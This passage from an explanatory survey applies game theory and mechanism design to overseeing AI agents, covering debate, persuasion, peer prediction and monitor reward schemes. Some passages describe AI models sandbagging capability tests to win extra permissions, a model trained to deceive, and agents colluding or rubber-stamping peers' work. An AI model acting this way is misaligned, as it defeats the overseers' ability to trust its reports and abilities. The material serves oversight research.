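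Rival agents make this inference unnecessary. Milgrom and Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition can promote disclosure. When a coder wants approval, a reviewer wants rejection and both hold the complete file on a program, the overseer in every equilibrium makes the decision it would make with all the evidence. If it were about to approve a program that it would reject after reading the whole file, the reviewer could hand over the file. The coder could do the same if the overseer were about to reject a program that the file would lead it to approve.

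This is outcome uniqueness, and it holds even if the overseer is too naive to draw conclusions from silence. The agents may still leave evidence undisclosed if it would not change the decision. But each agent must have all the evidence relevant to the decision and be able to present all of it. In feature debate, where each agent can make only a limited number of arguments, both agents may be unable to do this, so the guarantee fails.

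### Agents that can only assert

When the overseer cannot verify anything the agents say, their reports are cheap talk. Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the reports carry no information and the overseer ignores them, so results about truthful cheap talk can show that a truthful equilibrium exists but not that every equilibrium is truthful.

With two agents, a truthful equilibrium may not even exist, because contradictory reports do not reveal who lied. Suppose the overseer must decide how much testing a program needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reviewer always wants 0.3 more than the right amount, and the coder always wants 0.3 less. If the reviewer reports 0.55 and the coder reports 0.45, the overseer cannot tell which of them lied.

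If 0.45 is right, the reviewer has lied and prefers any amount above 0.45 to the truth. If 0.55 is right, the coder has lied and prefers any amount below 0.55. Every amount on the scale is above 0.45 or below 0.55, so any choice the overseer makes rewards one of the two possible lies, and no equilibrium can be fully truthful. The general condition in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) implies that this happens whenever two equal and opposite biases each exceed a quarter of the scale.

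If both agents want too much testing, simultaneous reports work better than sequential ones. The overseer can adopt the lower of the two figures, so an agent gains nothing by overstating if the other doesn't. This fails when the agents speak in turn, because the second can go along with the first one's exaggeration. Krishna and Morgan found in *A model of expertise* (2001) that consulting two experts in sequence never helps when their biases point the same way. It always helps when their biases are opposed, but if each expert speaks only once, no equilibrium reveals the whole truth. A longer debate that allows rebuttal can have a fully truthful equilibrium.

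When a decision has several parts, the overseer can ask each agent only about matters on which it has no reason to lie. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that fully truthful reporting is then generically possible, however strong the conflict of interest. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate his method with a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. The policymaker sets military spending by the left-wing analyst's report and education spending by the right-wing analyst's. The left-wing analyst can then only move money between the military and healthcare, and on that choice the analyst and the policymaker agree.

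But the two reports may add up to more than 100% of the budget. The policymaker then needs a response that rewards neither analyst for causing the contradiction. Here the policymaker can give everything to healthcare, which leaves nothing for the analysts' favourite items. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when biases can be arbitrarily large, a fully truthful equilibrium exists only if the problem has an outcome that punishes both agents in this way.

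With such a punishment, two honest AI agents whose estimates differ slightly could end up with the worst outcome for everyone. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also consider overseers that react only slightly to slight disagreements. If the decision has two parts and the range of possible answers has no sharp corners, such an overseer cannot get fully truthful reports unless the agents' biases point in the same direction. This is true however small the biases are.

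### What a single committed agent reveals

An agent that commits to a test in advance gives the overseer more information, because the overseer knows how often a faulty program would have produced the same result. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced this model, called Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. The agent's commitment prevents it from hiding or altering the result, but it can still choose a test that favours its aims.

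Suppose a program has a 0.3 probability of being sound, and the overseer approves a program only if it thinks the probability of soundness is at least 1/2. Without evidence, the overseer approves nothing. A coder that wants approval can choose a test that passes every sound program and three in seven faulty ones. The test passes 60% of programs, and half of those are sound, which is just enough for approval.

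The overseer reads every result correctly, but it wrongly approves 30% of programs and is right about the other 70%. It would have been right just as often if it had ignored the coder and rejected every program.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies this problem for several yes-or-no facts at once. The overseer wants to guess as many of them correctly as it can, and a single AI agent wants it to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the facts are independent, the overseer gains nothing from an agent that reports in its own interest, just as in the example.

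Correlated facts can leave the overseer better off, because the agent cannot change the overseer's belief about one fact without affecting its beliefs about others. If the overseer would get a fraction r of the facts right alone, it gets at most (1 + r)/2 right with the agent's help, so an overseer that starts at 70% can reach at most 85%. Since guessing alone always gets at least half right on average, the agent can improve the overseer's score by a factor of at most 3/2. The largest gain that Yachbes and Tardos construct is a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26, with six facts. These figures assume that an agent with several ways to report that are equally good for itself picks the one most useful to the overseer.

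### Two committed agents with opposed aims

This worked example, which is not taken from a paper, adds a reviewer that wants the program rejected. If the overseer approves the program, the coder gains 1 point and the reviewer loses 1. Whenever the overseer's belief is strictly between 0 and 1, one of the two agents would gain if the overseer learned the whole truth.

| Belief that the program is sound | Overseer's decision | Chance of approval if the truth came out | Who gains from the truth |
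|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | rejects | 0.2 | coder |
| 0.5 | approves | 0.5 | reviewer |
| 0.9 | approves | 0.9 | reviewer |

More generally, suppose the overseer's belief is p. If p is below 1/2, removing all doubt would raise the chance of approval from 0 to p, which the coder wants. If p is 1/2 or above, it would lower the chance from 1 to p, which the reviewer wants. So if each agent can add a further test that depends on the other's result, one of them has a reason to remove any remaining doubt, and full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome.

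The conclusion also holds if the agents choose their tests simultaneously and the tests' errors are unrelated, but the proof needs another step. Either agent could run a perfect test, and the overseer would then approve exactly the 30% of programs that are sound. The coder can therefore keep the approval rate from falling below 30%, and the reviewer can keep it from rising above that, so the rate is exactly 30% in every equilibrium.

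Suppose the coder's test leaves some doubt, and its most favourable inconclusive result makes the overseer 90% sure that a program is sound. The reviewer can choose a test that clears 90% of sound programs and flags the other 10%, along with every faulty one. A clearance proves that the program is sound. A flag reduces the odds that it is sound from 9:1 to 0.9:1, or about 47%, so the overseer rejects it. The overseer now approves no faulty programs and rejects some sound ones, so the approval rate falls below 30%. This is impossible in equilibrium, so the coder's test must leave no doubt.

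The coder can exploit any doubt the reviewer leaves in the same way. It chooses a test that exposes most faulty programs but passes the rest along with every sound one, which raises the approval rate above 30%. Both agents therefore reveal everything in every equilibrium, and their strategies are unique except for how they label the results.

The incentive to be thorough is still weak. If the reviewer runs a perfect test, the coder loses nothing by running a careless one. If the coder's test passes every sound program and 1% of faulty ones, even the reviewer's best reply lowers the approval rate only from 30% to about 29.3%.

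### When opposed interests are not enough

Suppose the overseer releases the program to a share of users equal to its belief that the program is sound, instead of approving or rejecting it. The coder gains that share and the reviewer loses it, so their interests are still directly opposed. But under Bayes' rule, the overseer's belief averages 0.3, its starting belief, whatever tests it sees. The coder therefore averages 0.3 points whether both agents reveal everything or both stay silent.

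Neither agent can affect its average payoff, so every pair of tests is an equilibrium, including no tests. If the agents stay silent, the overseer releases every faulty program to 30% of users. The same problem arises when the overseer publishes a risk score that one agent simply wants to raise and the other to lower.

Changing the overseer's response restores the incentive. Suppose the overseer releases the program to a share equal to its belief squared. At a belief of 0.3, the coder gets 0.09 if both agents stay silent but 0.3 on average if the truth comes out. Because p is greater than p² for any belief p between 0 and 1, the coder always gains on average by removing doubt. The reviewer would rather preserve the doubt but cannot undo what the coder reveals.

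These cases differ in whether the agents' payoffs are linear in the overseer's belief. Ravindran and Cui (2020) prove in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that when there are two possible states, every equilibrium fully reveals the truth if and only if the payoffs are nonlinear. With more states, the payoffs must be globally nonlinear, meaning that for every pair of states, some agent's payoff departs from a straight line as the overseer's belief moves from certainty of one state to certainty of the other.

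The condition is easy to check when the overseer chooses from a short list of actions. Except in special cases involving ties, the agents reveal the state in every equilibrium if and only if the overseer has a different best action in each state. In Ravindran and Cui's example, an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist commission reports on whether climate change poses a low, medium or high threat. The politician can pass no law, a weak law or a strong one. If each threat level calls for a different choice, the politician learns the level. If medium and high both call for a strong law, the lobbyists may not reveal which of the two it is, but the politician still learns enough to choose correctly.

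For a decision between two actions, it is enough that two agents prefer different actions. Their payoffs don't have to add up to zero. If the coder gains 10 points from approval and the reviewer gains 1 from rejection, rescaling the payoffs makes the game zero-sum without changing either agent's preferences. With more actions, Ravindran and Cui show that every equilibrium leads to nearly full revelation if the agents' payoffs are close to zero-sum payoffs that are globally nonlinear. They advise a decision maker who already has some experts to add the one who disagrees most with the existing experts.

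Full revelation may not help a panel that decides by majority vote. Ravindran and Cui describe three voters choosing between two politicians, with two equally likely states. The first voter slightly prefers politician 1 in one state and strongly prefers politician 2 in the other. The second voter has the same preferences with the states reversed, and the third always prefers politician 1. Without information, the first two voters elect politician 2. Once they know the state, one of them always votes with the third, and politician 1 wins. Competition reveals the state in every equilibrium, but the first two voters would be better off without the information.

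The agents also need good enough tests. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that competition can increase or decrease what agents reveal. Whatever their preferences, competing agents never reveal less than they would if they colluded, provided the available tests let each agent add roughly any further information to what the others reveal. Ravindran and Cui show that independent tests can be enough for full revelation when agents are opposed, but that full revelation can fail when each agent has only a few tests to choose from. One imperfect test may be enough if the agents can repeat it as often as they like, as with a clinical trial whose size they choose.

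### Agents whose biases cancel out

Most AI agents are neither perfectly aligned with the overseer nor directly opposed to one another. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) look for a guarantee that covers agents with partly shared aims. In their setup, each agent commits to a conversation rule, as a company does when it releases an AI model with fixed weights. The overseer sees the rules, questions the agents in the way that serves it best, and chooses an action.

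Their main condition is that some weighted average of the agents' utilities comes close to the overseer's own. For every action a and state y, it requires

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_k U_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is the overseer's utility, the U's are the agents' utilities, and all of them lie between 0 and 1. The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε is the largest remaining error. The convex hull of the agents' utilities is the set of all such weighted averages. The overseer does not need to know the weights.

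Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical models backed by different drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, and each drug's maker sponsors one model. The right drug is worth 0.6 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.4. Each model's utility is the doctor's utility plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug, or minus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes the rival's. Each model therefore gets more utility when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug, even if that drug is the wrong one. The two biases cancel, so the average of the models' utilities equals the doctor's and ε is zero.

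Suppose A is the right drug for 70% of patients and both models know which patients those are. If the models say nothing, the doctor always prescribes A.

| | Doctor | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models silent | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Doctor learns the right drug | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Silence is not an equilibrium, because B's model gains 0.18 by telling the doctor the truth. The general proof uses the same averaging. Any agent could switch to telling the overseer which action is best for the overseer, and the result would be the same whichever agent did so. In equilibrium, no agent gains from this switch, so it cannot raise the weighted average of their utilities. Since that average is within ε of the overseer's own utility, apart from the constant, the overseer must already be within 2ε of the best it could do.

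The first theorem of Collina and colleagues guarantees the quality of the overseer's decision in every Nash equilibrium among the agents, even if the agents do not reveal everything. It requires that a single perfectly aligned agent could lead the overseer to its best action.

The convex-hull condition does not replace global nonlinearity. In the worked case with a coder and a reviewer, the agents care only about approval, so no weighted average of their utilities depends on whether the program is sound. If the overseer values approving a sound program at 1, approving a faulty one at 0 and rejecting at 1/2, then ε is at least 1/2. The bound of 2ε is then at least 1, the full range of the overseer's utility, so it guarantees nothing, even though both agents reveal everything in every equilibrium. The convex-hull condition is more useful when there are many more states than actions, or when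 the agents' aims partly agree.

### Weaker assumptions and a simpler contest

The second set of results covers an overseer that can learn the value of each action only approximately. It honestly reports its current estimates in each round, then chooses an action at random, with better actions more likely. This prevents a small difference in what it learns from causing a large change in what it does. Collina and colleagues also assume that the overseer's information overlaps with the agents' enough that each is less useful once the other is known.

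The overseer then does nearly as well as possible in every equilibrium, but the theorem guarantees this only for impractically long conversations. With two actions, one choice of settings limits the loss to at most 0.14 beyond the 2ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the theorem's formula requires about 6 × 10²⁶ rounds. Real conversations might need far fewer, but the theorem does not show this.

A simpler contest avoids these assumptions. The overseer evaluates all the agents in advance and then uses only the one that serves it best. The agents it does not choose still care about its actions. If the overseer did more than 2ε worse than it would with a perfectly aligned agent, any of the agents could offer the aligned agent's conversation rule and be chosen. By the same averaging argument, at least one would gain by doing so. The overseer therefore loses at most 2ε in every equilibrium. An organisation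 could run such a contest by testing several models before contracting with one.

### How likely the biases are to cancel

One reason to expect the models' errors to cancel is that developers may all try to match the same utility function but err in different directions. Collina and colleagues show that if each model's utility equals the overseer's on average and the errors are independent, a large enough group will satisfy the condition. With 10 actions and 100 states, their formula requires about 2,400 models to get ε down to 0.05 with 99% probability. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because models trained on similar data may share the same errors. Adding copies of one model does not enlarge the convex hull.

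In an experiment, one prompted language model stood in for a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, and 100 rewordings of its prompt stood in for imperfectly aligned agents. The best weighted average of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single agent. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating given by real people, the reduction was about 71%. A simple average did worse on the films than the best single agent, so the improvement there depended on the weights. A test on opinion polls, with nine language models and real respondents, gave similar results.

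These results support the idea that a group can contain a better approximation than any of its members. They do not show that the theorems' condition holds, because the experiments measured average squared error, while ε is the largest error over all actions and states. A group could match a person's ratings closely on average and still share a large error on one important kind of case.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria of the contest in which the overseer picks one agent, using small games with about three to five states, three to nine actions and up to six agents. Even in the worst equilibrium, the overseer always did at least as well as the 2ε bound predicts, and in some games it did no better. Adding a second agent usually improved the overseer's outcome substantially. The agents in these simulations were tables of utilities that an algorithm could search, so the results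 are weak evidence about whether language models would find the same equilibria.

The guarantee can also fail when one model serves several overseers. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the contest to many users with different aims. If providers can offer each user a different model, and a version of the convex-hull condition holds for each user, then in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know. If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, there can be equilibria in which the models reveal essentially nothing. A provider may then withhold information from everyone because some users would use it in ways the provider dislikes. Ruling out these equilibria requires a stronger condition on the providers' aims.

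### When each agent knows something different

The overseer no longer gets full disclosure automatically when each agent holds information that the others lack, because no rival can reveal what an agent hides. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies agents that each know the quality of their own product and want the overseer to choose it.

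Suppose two coders each know only whether their own program is sound, and each program is independently sound with probability 0.3. The overseer adopts the program it thinks more likely to be sound, provided that probability is at least 1/2, and tosses a coin to break ties. If both coders use perfect tests, the overseer adopts each one's program 25.5% of the time. If one coder switches to the earlier test that passes 60% of programs, the overseer adopts that coder's program whenever it passes and the rival's is faulty. This happens 42% of the time, so truthful testing by both is not an equilibrium.

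Stronger competition can make truthful testing an equilibrium. Suppose each program is sound with probability 0.9 and one coder tests truthfully. If the other coder's program seems 50% likely to be sound to the overseer, it will usually lose, because its rival will usually have been proven sound. Each coder then does best to prove its sound programs sound, even though this exposes the faulty ones. In this example, truthful testing by both coders is an equilibrium whenever each program's probability of being sound is at least two thirds. Teja and colleagues work out the general conditions on the overseer's initial beliefs, including cases where the overseer believes the programs' qualities are correlated.

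They also prove that an overseer can achieve a truthful equilibrium for any initial beliefs if it commits in advance to how it will act on the evidence. In the example, it could commit to adopting only programs it is certain are sound. A coder then gains nothing by mixing faulty programs with sound ones, and it does strictly better by proving every sound program sound, whatever its rival does. But the overseer has to keep its word and turn down a program it believes is 99% likely to be sound. If no available test is perfectly reliable, it would have to reject every program under this rule.

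## Rewards for agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown

In the examples with a coder and a reviewer, the overseer knew what each agent wanted and could work out how it would respond to a rule. With a trained AI model, the overseer may not know what the model wants or what it can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to set rewards in that situation. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested agents will produce it.

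In the model, an agent's type fully describes its preferences, the actions it can take and the information it can get. The agent knows its type, but the overseer does not. The overseer commits to a rule that bases rewards on what the agent reports about its type and what it then does. A report can be any earlier behaviour that affects how the overseer treats the agent, such as how it performs on a capability test.

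A model can hide its abilities by failing a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test of problems it can't solve. In one example, an overseer uses a test result to decide which actions to permit. If more capable models are less biased, the overseer does as well as if it knew each model's ability and bias. If more capable models are more biased, a capable model would fail the test to get the freedom meant for weak and harmless ones, so the overseer can do no better than give every model the same permissions.

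### What the revelation principle delivers

Because of the revelation principle, an overseer doesn't have to search through every possible combination of questions, tests and negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues prove that any equilibrium outcome of a complicated scheme is also an equilibrium outcome of a simple one, in which each agent honestly reports its type, receives a recommended plan and follows it.

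In the proof, a program plays the complicated scheme for the agents. Each agent tells the program its type, and the program makes the moves this type would have made. If an agent could gain by lying to the program, it could also have gained in the original scheme by imitating another type, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

Because the agents act as well as report, the rewards must also ensure that no agent gains by combining a false report with a later action. For example, a model could pretend to be weak, receive the permissions meant for a weak model, and then use them for something a weak model could not do.

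The principle does not rule out other equilibria of the simple scheme, in which several agents may tell lies that fit together. Economists call it partial implementation when some equilibrium gives the desired outcome and full implementation when every equilibrium does. Full implementation is the same as outcome uniqueness. Bergemann and colleagues mostly aim for partial implementation. They leave robust full implementation to future work and expect it could help deter collusion.

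### What full implementation requires

In the 1970s, Eric Maskin identified a condition that any fully implementable rule must meet. Suppose the rule selects outcome A in one state of the world, and in a second state no agent prefers any outcome to A that it didn't already prefer to A in the first. The rule must then select A in the second state too. The strategies that led to A are still an equilibrium, because no agent has gained a new reason to deviate. With three or more agents, this condition and one mild addition are enough to make a rule fully implementable.

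The condition limits what an overseer can learn from agents' statements alone. Suppose two coders want their program approved whether or not it is faulty. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so every equilibrium for a sound program is also an equilibrium for a faulty one. A scheme based only on their statements therefore cannot make every equilibrium truthful, as with cheap talk.

Evidence helps because what the agents can show depends on the truth. Suppose that when a program is faulty, both coders hold a log that proves the fault. Approval is worth 1 point to each coder, and the overseer gives 2 points to any coder that shows a valid log. A coder that stays silent about the fault gets at most 1 point, while one that shows the log gets 2 whatever the other does, so showing it is strictly dominant. Nobody can forge a log for a sound program.

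Navin Kartik and Olivier Tercieux studied the general case in *Implementation with Evidence* (2012). Their condition is weaker than Maskin's because it also accounts for differences in the available evidence, and every rule meets it if agents have even a slight preference for honesty. Bergemann and colleagues also cite Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012) on agents that can prove only part of what they claim. Agents' abilities in Bergemann and colleagues' model are evidence of this kind, but they use it to limit which lies an agent can tell, not to rule out every bad equilibrium.

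### Scoring agents on each other's reports

When the agents' information is correlated, the overseer can score each agent on how well its report predicts the other's. In an example by Bergemann and colleagues, the right action for both agents is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents see a high signal. If it is 0, one agent, picked at random, sees a low signal and the other sees a high one. Each agent prefers action 1 in either case.

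An agent with a high signal thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other agent's signal is also high. An agent with a low signal is certain that the other's is high. The overseer treats each report as the forecast that an agent with that signal would make, and scores it with a quadratic rule, which gives a forecaster its best average score when it states its true belief.

| | Other agent reports high | Other agent reports low |
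|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports high** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports low** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is truthful, an agent with a high signal averages 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying. An agent with a low signal gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. The overseer also subtracts whatever an agent gains from taking action 1 and allows only the action that the reports call for. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, and both agents always take the right action.

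The same table has an untruthful equilibrium, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose agent A reports high and agent B reports low, whatever they see. Neither gains by switching, since A's reward would fall from 1/9 to −1 and B's from 1 to 7/9. Both agents always take action 0, which is wrong half the time. B even prefers this equilibrium, because B averages only 2/3 when both agents are truthful.

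The truthful equilibrium also depends on the overseer knowing what each type believes. If an agent with a high signal believes the other agent's signal is high with probability above 5/6, instead of 2/3, it does better to report low. If two types have different aims but the same beliefs about the other agent, the overseer cannot use these scores to distinguish them.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that, when all types have different beliefs, such scores can support any behaviour the agents can carry out. The overseer must multiply the scores by at least M/δ, where M is the largest difference between two types' own payoffs and δ is the smallest squared distance between their beliefs. If M is 1 and two types put the chance of a high signal at 50% and 51%, δ is 0.0002 and the multiplier must be at least 5,000. The theorem assumes that rewards can be this large and cost the overseer nothing.

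### Peer prediction and its empty equilibria

These scores are a form of peer prediction, the family of payment rules that the candy experiment tested. To favour truth, many of these rules pay only for agreement beyond what chance would produce. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies one such rule to language models that judge whether an answer is correct.

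Suppose two judges assess ten answers. Both say "correct" four times, both say "incorrect" four times, and they disagree once each way. The overseer multiplies the two agreement counts, subtracts the product of the two disagreement counts, and gets 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. It repeats this for another ten answers and pays the product of the two results, which is 225 if the second result is also 15. If one judge always says "correct" and the other does so half the time, they still agree on half the answers, but the result is 5 × 0 − 5 × 0 = 0.

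Chen, Zhu and colleagues show that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy under this rule, though only weakly. When one judge always says "correct", the payment is zero whatever the other does, so it is an equilibrium for both judges to always say "correct". A judge that reverses all its verdicts also loses nothing, because both results become −15 and their product is still 225.

Every peer-prediction rule has uninformative equilibria. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that if the other agents' reports do not depend on what they learned, an agent has no reason to base its own report on what it learned. Designers have therefore tried to make truthful reporting the equilibrium with the highest reward. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) achieves this for symmetric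 agents with yes-or-no signals.

This assumes that the agents have nothing else to coordinate on. Students who grade essays can all base their grades on length, which they can see at a glance. AI reviewers could do the same with the length of a program or the style of its comments. A rule designed without knowledge of how the signals are distributed cannot distinguish reports of one signal from reports of another. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that for every such rule, if learning the truth takes effort, there are settings in which all agents earn more by reporting an easily observed signal.

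### Removing them with occasional checks

University classes have faced this problem when students grade each other's homework. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes one class in which students did best when the grades they gave matched the consensus. By the thirteenth assignment, 60% of them gave the maximum grade to everything they reviewed.

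Occasional checks by the instructor can break such a consensus. Suppose everyone gives 10 points to homework that deserves 6. A grader's penalty is the squared difference between its grade and a reference grade, which is the instructor's 10% of the time and the other graders' average otherwise. Its best reply is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Once everyone gives 9.6, the best reply is 9.24, and the grades keep falling towards 6. If reviewing takes no effort, any positive rate of checks therefore removes the untruthful equilibria. This works because graders can move slightly towards the truth, which they can't do with yes-or-no reports. For those, the rate of checks has to exceed a threshold, as with audits of agreed answers.

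The effort of reviewing also creates a threshold. With typical course weights and five minutes per review, de Alfaro and colleagues calculate that each student needs at least a 50% chance of having reviewed something the instructor also graded. In a class of 100 where each student reviews five pieces of homework, the instructor has to grade at least 13, and this number grows with class size.

Arranging reviewers in a tree keeps the overseer's work constant as levels are added. The overseer checks one item from each reviewer at the top, each top reviewer checks one item from every reviewer directly below them, and so on. No reviewer knows which of their items will be checked. If reviewing takes no effort, truthful reporting is the only equilibrium, because the top reviewers have to match the overseer and everyone else has to match a truthful reviewer above them. If the overseer has ten reviewers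 at the top and each reviewer has ten below them, three levels contain 1,110 reviewers, and the overseer checks ten items. If reviewing takes effort, the penalty for getting caught has to exceed ten times the effort saved with this branching.

The share of students who gave only maximum grades was 24.3% before instructors could add their own grades, and 11.3% in assignments where instructors did so. About 27% of the top grades that instructors reviewed were more than 10% away from the instructor's own grade, so de Alfaro and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that unjustified top grades effectively ceased. The comparison also covers different assignments, so the instructors' checks may not explain the whole drop.

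If the overseer has to check some reports anyway, it may not need peer prediction. It could reward agents for matching the truth when it checks and pay them a fixed amount otherwise. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, with no more checks than a scheme combining checks and peer prediction needs to make truthful reporting the best-paid equilibrium. The proof assumes that, without checks and ignoring effort, agents would earn more in an equilibrium based on an easily observed signal than in the truthful one. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that this assumption already rules out any useful peer prediction. The assumption may still suit AI agents that share training data and notice the same superficial features.

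### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a small "expert" model predict another participant's answer:

score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If an answer raises the expert's probability for the other answer from 0.2 to 0.4, its reward is log 2, or about 0.69. When everyone starts with the same beliefs, truthful answers form an equilibrium whose rewards are at least as high as those of any other. Another equilibrium can tie with it, for example if all participants swap "yes" and "no" and the expert knows it, because their answers then predict each other just as well.

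Qiu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again on peer scores from a 135-million-parameter expert. The second round recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a seven-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still exposed deception when the deceptive model was over 100 times the expert's size. The researchers suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the answer it is given, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

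The scores became less reliable as more participants lied. With four copies of one model and a seven-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher overall when only one participant's behaviour varied. The correlation between score and accuracy across groups of questions also differed by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

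Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that their judging scheme improves accuracy by over 10% on several question-answering benchmarks. They also prove that the judges converge to a truthful equilibrium, but their scheme keeps each judge's behaviour close to a reference such as truthful reporting, which largely excludes the uninformative equilibria from the start.

Rewards based on outcomes can also lead agents to stop checking. In *PROVE* (2026), a language-model agent earns an average of 10p points for accepting a peer's work and 10(1 − p) for rejecting it, where p is the chance that the peer is right. If p is 80%, accepting without evidence earns 8 points and rejecting earns 2. Agents that learned from this feedback drifted towards collusion. A penalty for accepting bad work helps only if its size is matched to p, which differs between tasks and changes during training. A very large penalty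 makes rewards vary so much that a few rare events dominate them. Multiplying scores by 5,000 has the same practical problem.

### Coupling the rewards of two agents

Bergemann and colleagues get a unique equilibrium when two agents have opposing biases. Each agent sees a number θ and chooses an action, a₁ or a₂. The overseer wants both actions to equal θ, but agent i wants its own action to be off by a bias bᵢ:

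overseer's payoff = −(a₁ − θ)² − (a₂ − θ)²

agent i's payoff = −(aᵢ − θ − bᵢ)²

The overseer does not know the biases, but it does know a decreasing curve that links them. In the simplest case, b₂ = −b₁. The general formula for the rewards then reduces to a shared penalty for disagreement:

reward to each agent = −½(1/η − 1)(a₂ − a₁)²

The overseer chooses η, a small positive number. If the biases are 0.3 and −0.3 and η is 0.1, the penalty is 4.5 times the squared disagreement, and the agents choose θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03. Without the penalty, each would differ from θ by 0.3. Reducing η to 0.01 brings both within 0.003 of θ but raises the penalty factor to 49.5.

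For every pair of biases on the curve and every θ, this is the only Nash equilibrium. Each agent's payoff has a single peak for any given action by the other, and the two best replies coincide at only one point. The overseer therefore gets nearly what it wants without assuming that the agents settle on a favourable equilibrium.

The result depends on the biases lying on a known curve. If both biases are 0.3, the agents agree on θ + 0.3 and incur no penalty. This reward makes the average of the two errors equal the average of the two biases, so it corrects only biases that cancel out. Two copies of one model would probably have the same bias. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the biases do not lie on a known curve.

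### A weak monitor that chooses a stronger agent's rewards

The last example has a strong agent, the actor, and a weak monitor. The actor sees θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and chooses an action a. The monitor can't see θ but knows the actor's bias, b, perhaps from reading the actor's reasoning. The monitor also has a bias, w.

| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Overseer | −(a − θ)² |
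| Actor | −(a − θ − b)² |
| Monitor | −(a − θ − w)² |

The overseer decides how much control to give the monitor. It can let the monitor approve the actor or replace its choice with a fixed action of 1/2, restrict the actor to a set of actions, or choose any reward schedule. When w is 0.1, the formulas in the paper give these average losses for the overseer:

| The monitor chooses | Loss if b = 0 | Loss if b = 0.3 |
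|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | 0 | 0.090 |
| A set of permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Any reward schedule | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with full control over the rewards makes the actor choose θ + w. This improves the choices of a badly biased actor but worsens those of a good one, so giving the monitor more control can leave the overseer worse off.

The overseer can remove the monitor's bias too by offering it a limited menu of schedules, one for each possible value of b. Choosing a schedule amounts to reporting a bias, b̂. If the overseer knows only that w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the following schedules work:

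- For an action a between 0 and 1, the reward is −2b̂a.
- For the action 1.8, it is 0.64 − 3.6b̂.
- For the action −0.8, it is 0.64 + 1.6b̂.
- All other actions are forbidden.

The first line cancels the actor's bias. When b̂ equals b, the actor's total payoff is −(a − θ)² plus terms that do not depend on a, so it chooses θ. The two extreme actions give the monitor a reason to report b truthfully. Suppose b is 0.3 and w is 0.1. If the monitor reported 0.2, it would get its favourite action, θ + 0.1, whenever θ is below 0.9, but the actor would choose 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss would be 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it reported 0.3.

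Bergemann and colleagues call the truthful choice uniquely optimal. For every w within the bound and every b, the monitor does strictly worse with any other schedule on the menu. The actor then does strictly worse with any action other than θ, except when θ is exactly 0 or 1, which has probability zero.

This uniqueness assumes that the actor will give its best reply to whichever schedule the monitor picks, as subgame perfection requires. Under Nash equilibrium alone, the actor could make an empty threat to choose 1.8 unless the monitor reports 0.2, and the monitor would then report 0.2.

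The extreme actions also make honest mistakes harmful. If the monitor misreads a bias of 0.3 as 0.2 and reports it in good faith, the overseer loses 0.081 on average, almost as much as the 0.09 it would lose with an uncorrected actor. The overseer also has to permit an action of 1.8 that it would want to stop. If the monitor expects the overseer to step in, the threat no longer deters the monitor, and it reports 0.2.

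### When the agent already has a stake in the decision

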